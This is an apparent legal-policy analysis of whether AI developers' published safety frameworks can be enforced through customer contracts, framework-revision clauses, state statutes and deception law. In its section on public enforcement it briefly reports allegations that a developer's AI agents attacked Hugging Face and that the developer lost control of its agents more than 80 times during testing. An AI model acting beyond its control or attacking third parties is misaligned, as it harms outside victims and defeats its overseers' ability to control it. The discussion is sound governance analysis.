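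Another promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or are about to, can make strong arguments for those models' safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it can. A weaker promise applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match the standard, but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

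Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

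The difference matters when the evidence about competitors is poor, as it usually will be. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm what a competitor has done. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information. A customer that incorporated both documents into its contracts would therefore get more protection from OpenAI's, even though both companies allow for competition.

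Events in November 2026 show how little Appendix A may require. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its observations of current ones. In a document dated the day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A customer could use the announcement to argue that Anthropic would "imminently develop" a highly capable model. But the duty to delay would still depend on clear evidence that no competitor was close, and the leading developers are only months apart.

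Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has promised a report that will include where the company stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The report may cover whether Anthropic thinks any part of Appendix A now applies.

These commitments can also end without a revision. If Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, its promise to delay lapses. OpenAI could likewise reduce a safeguard under its existing framework. Part 3 of the specimen clause requires notice only when a developer weakens a commitment, and the developer could say it had merely applied the commitment as written.

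### Current version or fixed version

The simplest way to allow revision is for the contract to incorporate whatever version of the framework is current. But the developer's promise to follow the framework may then be illusory, meaning that the developer remains entirely free not to perform. Such a promise gives the customer nothing, so it can't serve as consideration. The purchase contract would survive, because the developer also supplies the model, but the customer might have paid for a safety promise that the developer could remove by revising the framework.

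Under California law, a promise can bind a company even if the company is free to end it later. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers that it would offer them job security unless its business changed materially. It later ended the policy, and the managers argued that a promise the company could end was illusory. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, holding that the policy bound the company while it was in force. The company could end it after a reasonable time if it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits that employees had already earned. An arbitrator could apply the same reasoning to a safety framework, though *Asmus* concerned employment, and two companies can agree on different terms.

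The implied covenant of good faith is a further limit. It bars each party from depriving the other of the agreement's benefits and requires a party with a discretionary power to use it honestly. But it rarely overrides an express right. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had the right to market the singer Tom Waits's early recordings or not to market them. The California Court of Appeal refused to use the covenant to restrict that choice, because the company had given other consideration and the contract was not illusory without the restriction.

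A customer with a current-version clause would be in a similar position, because it would receive the model however the developer changed the framework. The duty of good faith would probably not prevent a revision like version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted openly and with stated reasons.

Current-version incorporation still gives the customer some protection, because the developer must follow its framework as written until it revises the text. A developer that skipped a required test without first revising its framework would be in breach. Current-version incorporation is therefore a reasonable fallback for a customer that can't obtain the specimen clause.

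Fixing the version in each contract could leave a developer owing different promises to different customers. Suppose one bank attached version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to a three-year contract in June 2025, and another attached version 3.0 in March 2026. Without a right to revise, Anthropic would owe the first bank a pause that it did not owe the second. It would have to keep the old promise for everyone until June 2028 or breach the first contract.

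Part 3 of the specimen clause avoids this. If Anthropic had given notice on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, the old commitment to the first bank would have ended on 25 April. To change the policy for both banks on 24 February, Anthropic would have had to give notice by 26 December 2025.

A framework usually includes a statement that the developer will keep updating it, so a customer who fixes the version by attaching the whole document also incorporates that statement. The developer could then argue that the contract itself permits free revision. Parts 3 and 8 counter this argument by setting the terms for weakening the framework and giving the clause priority over the developer's policies.

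Fixing the text also wouldn't stop a developer's beliefs from changing. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a lead would still end when Anthropic no longer believed it had one. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a buyer agreed to purchase land for a shopping centre if he could obtain leases that satisfied him. The Supreme Court of California held that his promise was not illusory, because he had to judge the leases in good faith. Anthropic would likewise have to assess its lead honestly, but an honest mistake would not be a breach.

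### The clause tested on actual revisions

The table applies parts 1 and 3 of the specimen clause to revisions since April 2025, assuming that the customer had attached the preceding version and that Schedule B listed every commitment that changed, though a real list would be shorter. The entries for Anthropic follow its dated notes and the changelog in version 3.4.

| Revision | What changed | Weakening? | Public notice | Would part 3 require 60 days' notice? |
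|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2, 15 April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion; let OpenAI reduce safeguards if a competitor lacked them; added reports on safeguards | Mixed | None | Yes |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its ASL-3 security must withstand | Yes | None | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause and moved stronger future security to industry recommendations; added Risk Reports and a roadmap | Mixed | None | Yes |
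| Anthropic 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may pause at any time | Arguable | None | Expert decides |
| Anthropic 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers | No | None | No |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changed the rules on separate risk analyses | Depends on whether the new threshold is harder to reach | None | Expert decides |
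| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 28 May 2026 | Added a second framework and left the first in place | No | None | No |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for AI research and staff access to full Risk Reports; required disclosure of redactions | Mixed | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI, Astra restrictions, August 2026 | Added monitoring and isolation | No | Announced 11 days after the monitoring rule began | No |
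| OpenAI, new safeguards, 18 November 2026 | Added rules for research, internal use and release | No, unless they replace a stronger commitment | Not stated | Only if they do |

Anthropic clearly weakened at least one commitment in three of its six revisions, and whether it did so in two others is debatable. It dated its notes on versions 2.2 to 3.3 the day each version took effect. That satisfies the policy, in which Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date". Statutes on publishing changes add their own duties, but a customer who relied on the policy alone could learn of a change only on the day it took effect.

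Notice would have mattered most for version 2.2, the smallest of the three clear weakenings. Anthropic called it a "minor revision" to a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard previously excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

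That may be right, but Anthropic first switched on ASL-3 safeguards in the same month. With 60 days' notice from 14 May, the stricter standard would have applied until 13 July 2025. Anthropic would have had to defend the relevant models against more kinds of insider, delay them or breach the contract. A notice requirement would make revisions hardest just before a standard first applies.

Notice of version 3.0 would probably have changed little about Anthropic's conduct in the spring of 2026. Anthropic rewrote the policy before the company reached the higher levels at which the pause would have mattered, and Williams and Freund found that it lowered none of its existing safeguards. Customers would mainly have gained written reasons for the change and a chance to leave over a promise about future models. Sending the notice to hundreds of companies would also have made the change public before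 it took effect, so outside critics could have responded while the board could still reconsider.

In the arguable cases, the dispute is over wording. The version 3.0 threshold for AI research, two years of progress in one, could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to satisfy because doubling research effort need not double progress. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the substance, though it listed "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog. Customers could call the revision a clarification or a narrowing, depending on how they had read version 3.0.

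Version 3.4 narrowed the same threshold again. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. The version also loosened some reporting rules and tightened another. Anthropic may now show its complete Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and a report may omit events from the 30 days before publication. But Anthropic must now disclose that it has redacted something.

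A customer should not be able to leave because a developer removes a completed goal from its roadmap. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic removed a goal to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the outside participants in its reward scheme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months before the target date.

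### What should count as a weakening

When a revision adds some commitments and cuts others, the result depends on whether the parties judge the whole framework or each commitment separately. Judging the whole framework resembles OpenAI's promise about its Security Measures, which concerns the overall security of the service.

Developers would have a sensible reason to prefer that test. A company that replaces an unworkable promise with several useful ones may have improved its framework, and it should not lose customers for doing so. But the expert would have to decide whether Risk Reports and a roadmap are worth more than a promise to pause. Williams and Freund changed their overall view of version 3.0 after studying it more closely, and another expert could reasonably have reached the opposite view. Under this test, the most important weakening in the table might not count as a weakening.

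Judging each commitment separately gives the expert a narrower question. The parties could add this definition to part 3:

> A revision weakens a listed commitment if it removes, narrows or delays the commitment, or makes it conditional, so that the Developer may do something the earlier text ruled out. A change to a threshold, definition or exception counts if it has this effect. Improvements elsewhere in the framework do not offset the weakening. Removing a commitment the Developer has completed does not count as weakening it.

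The expert would then look for an action that breaks the old text and complies with the new one. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could deploy a model that the old promise to pause would have held back, so the revision is a weakening despite its new reporting duties. The change in staff access to Risk Reports in version 3.4 is also a weakening, despite the new duty to disclose redactions. Version 3.2 is not a weakening because it only added powers for the Trust. For version 3.1, the expert would still have to judge what the earlier text meant, and no definition can remove that need.

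This test is strict, and a customer could abuse it. A bank that had found a cheaper supplier might use a harmless change to escape its minimum spend. Limiting the test to "material" weakenings would help, but the developer could then argue every time that a change was not material, as the label "minor revision" for version 2.2 suggests. A short Schedule B is a better protection, since few customers need it to list details such as the number of employees who can read a Risk Report.

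The developer should also be able to substitute a new commitment if it convinces the expert that the new one protects at least as well against the same risk. Anthropic might have justified its move from three-month to six-month testing in 2024 this way, if it could show that the less frequent tests were more reliable. It could not have replaced the pause with Risk Reports, because a report doesn't hold back a dangerous model.

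The definition still covers only revisions, so it misses commitments that lapse under their own terms. The parties could require the developer to tell the customer promptly when it relies on an exception tied to competitors or decides that such a commitment no longer applies, and let the customer leave as if the developer had weakened the commitment. A 60-day wait would be too much to ask, since the developer bargained for the exception in the version both sides signed. The customer would at least learn in time to act that Anthropic no longer believed it had a lead, or that OpenAI had reduced a safeguard because of a competitor.

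## The case for leaving enforcement to statutes and public authorities

A developer that breaks its own safety framework may already face action by a public authority. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from any that don't. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. If public enforcement works, customers have less reason to ask for the specimen clause and developers have more reason to refuse it.

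### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

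A company that materially modifies its framework has to explain the change only afterward, by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Some information goes only to the state. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework. An exception, reproduced by Counsel Stack, protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

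According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls the $1 million maximum high, but it is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

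New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out that this office can make rules, so New York could later require more than the statute does.

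The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, put it into practice and send it to the Commission's AI Office. They must also explain in a changelog how and why they changed the framework in each update. A signatory that departs from its framework breaks the Code, but because the Code is voluntary, the Commission can fine the signatory only for breaching the Act.

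| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it, on California's model | Follow it and send it to the AI Office; publish a summary where this helps to reduce risk |
| Explaining changes | Within 30 days after the change | On California's model | Changelog with each update |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
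| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Can a customer sue under it? | No | No | No, but a company that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Commission able to fine since 2 August 2026 |

Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315, and a customer there should ask the same questions of that measure.

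The federal government has tried to override state laws of this kind. The National Law Review noted that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. The Federal Communications Commission had also opened an inquiry that suggested it might use its powers against state AI laws. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) records the objections of 24 attorneys general.

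An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Overriding one would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September 2026. Developers have also asked states to defer to other regimes. OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

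### Deception law and promises to the public

Deception law can cover safety promises that fall outside these statutes. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Privacy policies are a close parallel because companies write, publish and revise them much as AI developers do with their safety frameworks.

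The Facebook case shows how the FTC can enforce a company's public promises, and the main limit on that power. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order on how it handled users' data, settling charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so a developer might face a large penalty only if it misled the public, accepted an order and then broke it. Customers cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act.

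States have their own consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm. The suits mention cybersecurity incidents but mostly concern how ChatGPT interacts with its users. A broader demand, reported in Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), would restrict OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users and would keep improving them. No court has ruled on the allegations.

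California's own suit, filed on 16 November, bears more directly on the safety frameworks. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, and says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

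OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). He also cited OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards. The claims in this case, too, are still allegations.

Bonta based the case on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. The complaint's caption does not mention SB 53, even though that law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. Bonta may have chosen the other laws for their remedies. SB 53 provides for a penalty, whereas he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. One defendant would need 400 violations to reach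 SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation, but a court might count a great many.

The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements about any safety practice, in any document. The phrase "internal policies" may include rules OpenAI never published, which a customer could not have attached to a contract.

Public officials and companies have also made promises with no enforcement procedure. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", empower an internal team to run them, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way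 to enforce it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks publishing the agreement may have given it some legal force, because the FTC could act against a company that broke a public promise. It also asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the voluntary approach and argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks.

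The FTC theory works better for some of these promises than for others. Whether a company hired an auditor is a factual question, and a company that falsely claimed to have hired one would be an ordinary target for the FTC. A claim that weak controls are robust would be much harder to prosecute. The theory also depends on the agency's willingness to act, and Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

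Even a determined prosecutor would struggle to use deception law against a developer that openly weakens its framework, because the developer has told the truth about the change. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained why it was dropping its promise to pause. Customers who had relied on that promise might argue that it had always been misleading, but Anthropic would point to the exceptions in the earlier text.

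### Why a public authority may be the better enforcer

Public authorities can demand evidence before they sue. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced a subpoena the state served on 29 September, seven weeks before the suit. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Even if Bonta is right, his office learned how often OpenAI said it had lost control of its agents, which no customer had a right to know. If a state with subpoena powers struggled to get answers, a company with a purchase contract would probably do worse.

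A court order would also protect people who have no contract with the developer. Under the specimen clause, a bank could end its contract with OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face could not use the bank's contract. People harmed by such an attack can already sue under other laws. Duball describes a class action over the incident that relies on California's law against unauthorised computer access. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to rebut the defence that the agents acted on their own.

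A deeper objection to contracts is that they would enforce different standards for different developers. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Meta, whose framework calls for safeguards only when a model has every capability that a given threat requires. OpenAI or Anthropic may act when a model has only some of those capabilities. Two similar models could therefore be treated differently, and contracts that incorporated each developer's framework would make both standards binding without improving the weaker one. The developer that had promised more would also be exposed to more claims.

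The paper proposes a regulator that sets common thresholds, requires audits, sees the test results and can impose fines. The precedent it uses is the stress test, which estimates how a bank would cope with a severe recession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed their own scenarios. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied standard scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to calculate the results.

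That is a good argument for a kind of law the United States does not yet have. SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds, so California's attorney general enforces each company's own standards, just as a customer would. The EU Code comes closer to a common standard because it calls for signatories' frameworks to be state of the art, and New York's new office could move in the same direction through its rules. For now, an American customer that insists on the specimen clause isn't displacing a uniform public standard.

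### When breaking the law also breaks the contract

SB 53 gives customers no right to sue, but some contracts contain a compliance-with-laws clause. In section D.1 of its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, Anthropic promises to comply with "all laws applicable to the provision" of its services.

Suppose Anthropic released a model to schools without running an evaluation that its framework required. SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow the framework, so skipping the evaluation would break state law. Because Anthropic promised each school that it would obey the law when providing the service, it would also breach the contract. A school could then sue over the violation, even though the legislature chose not to give schools that right.

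No court appears to have ruled on this argument. Anthropic could reply, among other things, that SB 53 regulates how a company manages catastrophic risk, whereas the clause covers only laws about supplying the service, such as privacy rules. That reply is strong when the failure happens during training or internal use, but weaker when the developer releases an inadequately tested model, because SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer reviews its assessments before deployment. The rule that courts read unclear language against its drafter would not help resolve a dispute over the wording, because section M.6 provides that neither side counts as the drafter.

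Anthropic could also argue that the customer is relying on the wrong document. SB 53 enforces the framework a developer publishes to comply with it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly for the same reason. A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy or the *Preparedness Framework* would violate SB 53 only if the developer's SB 53 framework contained or incorporated the same commitment. The EU Code raises a similar problem, because a voluntary code is not a law, even if a company follows it to comply with one.

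The most serious objection to enforcement through customer contracts concerns the attorney general's exclusive role. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had promised the federal government that they would respect statutory price limits. A California county sued as a beneficiary of those agreements, claiming that the manufacturers had overcharged its clinics. The US Supreme Court rejected the suit because the agreements only restated the statute and Congress had not allowed private suits under it.

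A developer would argue that a school is likewise trying to enforce a public statute through a contract. The school has a better answer than the county did, because it signed the contract itself and the developer chose to promise that it would obey the law. But a court could still hesitate to let every customer bring a claim that the legislature had reserved for one official.

In section L.1 of the K-12 terms, Anthropic also warrants that performing the contract "will not violate any of its corporate rules". A school could argue that a safety policy approved by Anthropic's board is a corporate rule, so supplying a model that the policy required Anthropic to hold back would breach the warranty. This argument doesn't depend on SB 53 and could cover the Responsible Scaling Policy directly. It is probably the weaker of the two arguments, because lawyers normally use such warranties to confirm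 that a company's charter and bylaws allow it to sign.

Winning either argument might not help a school much. The school can already end the contract whenever it likes, and Anthropic has 30 days to cure a material breach before the school may terminate because of it. Anthropic can also change the terms on 30 days' notice. A larger customer locked into a minimum spend would benefit more from the same promise.

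OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 appears to contain no general promise by OpenAI to obey the law. It makes narrower promises about matters such as security and personal data, so the argument would not get started there without a negotiated addition. A customer that could not obtain the specimen clause might ask for one sentence in its place:

> The Developer will comply with all laws that apply to the development, testing, internal use and supply of its models, including any law that requires it to follow its own safety framework.

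This wording answers the objection that SB 53 does not concern supply. A developer would find it awkward to refuse to promise a customer that it will obey the law, although its lawyers might object that every alleged violation would then become a contract dispute. The wording does not require the developer to notify the customer if it weakens its framework, and it gives the customer no clear right to leave. It also adds nothing to commitments outside the statutory framework.

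### What a contract could still add

The statutes let a developer revise its framework before explaining the change. If SB 53 had covered version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company would have had until 26 March 2026 to publish its justification. That is 90 days after the deadline for notice under part 3 of the specimen clause. Anthropic didn't use that extra time, so in practice the clause would have added the 60 days in which customers could object or prepare to leave.

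A contract also lets a customer bring a claim regardless of an official's priorities. California sued OpenAI four months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. An attorney general with a limited budget may well ignore a missed evaluation that harmed nobody, even if it violated SB 53.

Business customers can't easily fill that gap through the Unfair Competition Law. To sue under it, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and even then cannot recover damages. The California Court of Appeal held in *Linear Technology v. Applied Materials* (2007) that a company could not use the law for a dispute over contracts that involved neither the general public nor individual consumers. A large buyer with a negotiated agreement would probably have to rely on that agreement.

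The specimen clause could also make the public law more effective. SB 53 bans materially false statements about compliance with the statutory framework, and its text doesn't limit the ban to public statements. If an officer signed the annual certificate in part 4 knowing that the developer had broken that framework, the developer could owe the customer a remedy and the state a penalty. Confidentiality terms would not necessarily keep the certificate from the authorities. Anthropic's K-12 terms, for example, let a party disclose confidential information when the law requires it.

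Contracts matter most where no statute applies. A customer can use a contract to bind a developer whose revenue is below $500 million, or to include commitments that go beyond catastrophic risk. It can attach the *Preparedness Framework* to the contract, which would cover promises that OpenAI did not make to satisfy any law.

A contract might also survive a federal override of the state laws. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer scheme sued after the airline applied new rules to miles they had already earned. The US Supreme Court held that federal law blocked their claims under Illinois's consumer fraud statute but not their claims for breach of contract, because the airline had taken on its contractual obligations itself. Much would depend on Congress's wording. If it overrode SB 53 in similar terms, a customer that had attached the framework to its contract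 could still enforce it, while a customer with only a compliance-with-laws clause would have no state law to rely on.

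## Whether commitments this vague can be breached

A customer that attaches a safety framework to its contract can enforce it only if the wording is definite enough for a tribunal to tell performance from breach. Much of a framework consists of judgements, hopes and descriptions that don't meet this test. In *Ladas v. California State Automobile Association* (1993), insurance sales agents claimed that their employer had promised to keep their pay in line with the industry's. The California Court of Appeal rejected the claim, partly because a promise to consider what people earned elsewhere was too vague to create a contractual duty. Similarly, Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that, in situations its specific commitments don't cover, it "would strongly consider pausing" work on a model to make it safer.

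*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security Newswire, criticises the White House commitment of September 2026, in which developers "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain controls. The article's criticism comes from a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The official, whose team negotiated binding agreements with private companies, argues that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can falsify them, and would write "will" or "shall".

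That criticism also applies to some of what developers themselves publish. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, "an aspirational north star". A customer would gain almost nothing by attaching this page to a contract.

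The frameworks' commitments are harder to sort by verb, because "will" appears throughout. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators, but only if it decides that a model needs deeper testing and only "when available and feasible". Although "will" is firm, these conditions leave the decision to OpenAI.

### What tribunals do with vague words

Courts routinely apply vague terms in commercial contracts. In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1979), a brewer bought the Ballantine beer brands and promised its best efforts to maintain a high volume of sales, then let sales collapse to protect its profits. A federal appeals court, applying New York law, held that the brewer had broken its promise, although the promise did not require it to bankrupt itself. California courts judge best efforts by the diligence of a reasonable person in comparable circumstances. That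 comparison may favour a developer, since few companies build frontier models. If all of them skip a test, an expert will struggle to call the omission unreasonable.

Courts are just as familiar with the word "material". In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware judge let a buyer abandon its purchase of a drug maker with widespread data integrity problems. The drug maker had to keep certain promises "in all material respects", which the judge read as excluding trivial failures. He could also estimate the cost of the data problems, which he put at about a fifth of the company's value. A missed safety evaluation that harmed nobody has no obvious price, so an expert would find it harder to judge whether it was material.

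Tribunals also fill gaps in contracts. Section 1657 of California's Civil Code allows a reasonable time for performance when a contract doesn't specify one. OpenAI promises to publish information about its test results for major deployments but gives no deadline, so an arbitrator could supply one. But an arbitrator would not write a missing safeguard, such as a standard that a developer has promised to meet but hasn't yet written.

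Under California's Civil Code, courts read unclear language against its drafter only as a last resort. The US Supreme Court took the same view in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), when it refused to use this rule to find that an employer had agreed to class arbitration. The rule is more likely to apply to Schedule A of the specimen clause, which the developer wrote alone, than to a clause both sides negotiated.

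Promises that depend on the developer's own judgement can still bind it. *Mattei v. Hopper*, the case about the shopping-centre leases, distinguishes two standards. When a contract depends on a party's satisfaction with something like mechanical fitness, a court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. When the judgement involves too many factors for that test, the party only has to judge honestly. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by weighing all the available evidence, so a tribunal would probably ask only whether it did so honestly. A customer could argue for the reasonable-person standard on a narrower technical matter, such as whether a filter blocks the requests OpenAI designed it to block.

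### Why parties choose vague terms

Vagueness in a contract can be a sensible choice. Robert Scott and George Triantis's *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006) describes a trade-off between the cost of drafting a contract and the cost of enforcing it. Precise terms cost more to write because the parties must foresee what could happen. Vague terms cost less to write but more to litigate, though the tribunal applies them after the event, with information the parties lacked when they signed. Vague terms therefore suit deals that are hard to plan for and unlikely to end in a dispute.

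AI safety fits the first condition well. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified what share of total computing power its testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. The company replaced that figure with a general requirement in 2024 because it had found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), Albert Choi and Triantis also discuss the clauses that let a buyer withdraw from a takeover after a "material adverse change". They argue that the cost of litigating a vague clause can discourage a buyer from invoking it over something trivial. A vague safety standard might likewise discourage a bank from using a harmless lapse to escape its minimum spend.

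Both arguments assume that two parties bargained over the term. But a developer writes its framework alone, and a customer that attaches it to a contract bears the expense of enforcing vague wording without having negotiated anything in return, such as a lower price.

### Ten commitments sorted by what would break them

The table covers Anthropic's version 3.4 and OpenAI's two frameworks. It assumes that the developer has promised to follow the wording as it stands.

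| Type | Commitment | Developer | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated duty | Publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Anthropic | More than six months between reports |
| Dated duty | Publish an analysis within "30 days of determining" that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed publicly | Anthropic | No analysis by the 31st day after Anthropic's determination |
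| Conditional duty | If a model reaches a Critical threshold, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI | Developing a Critical model further before specifying them |
| Conditional duty | If a model is High in cybersecurity, require safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | OpenAI | Large-scale internal use without them, though OpenAI disputes when the duty applies |
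| Conditional duty | "Complete a full external review process" if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions | Anthropic | No outside review of such a report |
| Judgement | Deploy a High model only once its risks "are sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI | Deploying it without an honest finding that they are |
| Judgement | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate | Anthropic | Someone else decides, or the two decide dishonestly |
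| Aspiration | "Strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the specific commitments | Anthropic | Probably nothing |
| Aspiration | "Strive to avoid" cutting roadmap goals simply because Anthropic can't achieve them | Anthropic | At most, dropping a goal without trying to meet it |
| Description | Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" | OpenAI | Nothing |

A customer can check the first commitment by looking at dates. The 30-day deadline is less useful because it starts only when Anthropic decides that an internal model is significantly riskier. The duty of good faith would forbid the company from postponing that decision just to avoid the deadline, but the customer would have to show that this was the reason for the delay.

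OpenAI's duty to halt also depends on a decision by the company. When it restricted work on Astra in August 2026, it had made only a preliminary assessment and had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A customer would then have struggled to show that OpenAI had to halt everything.

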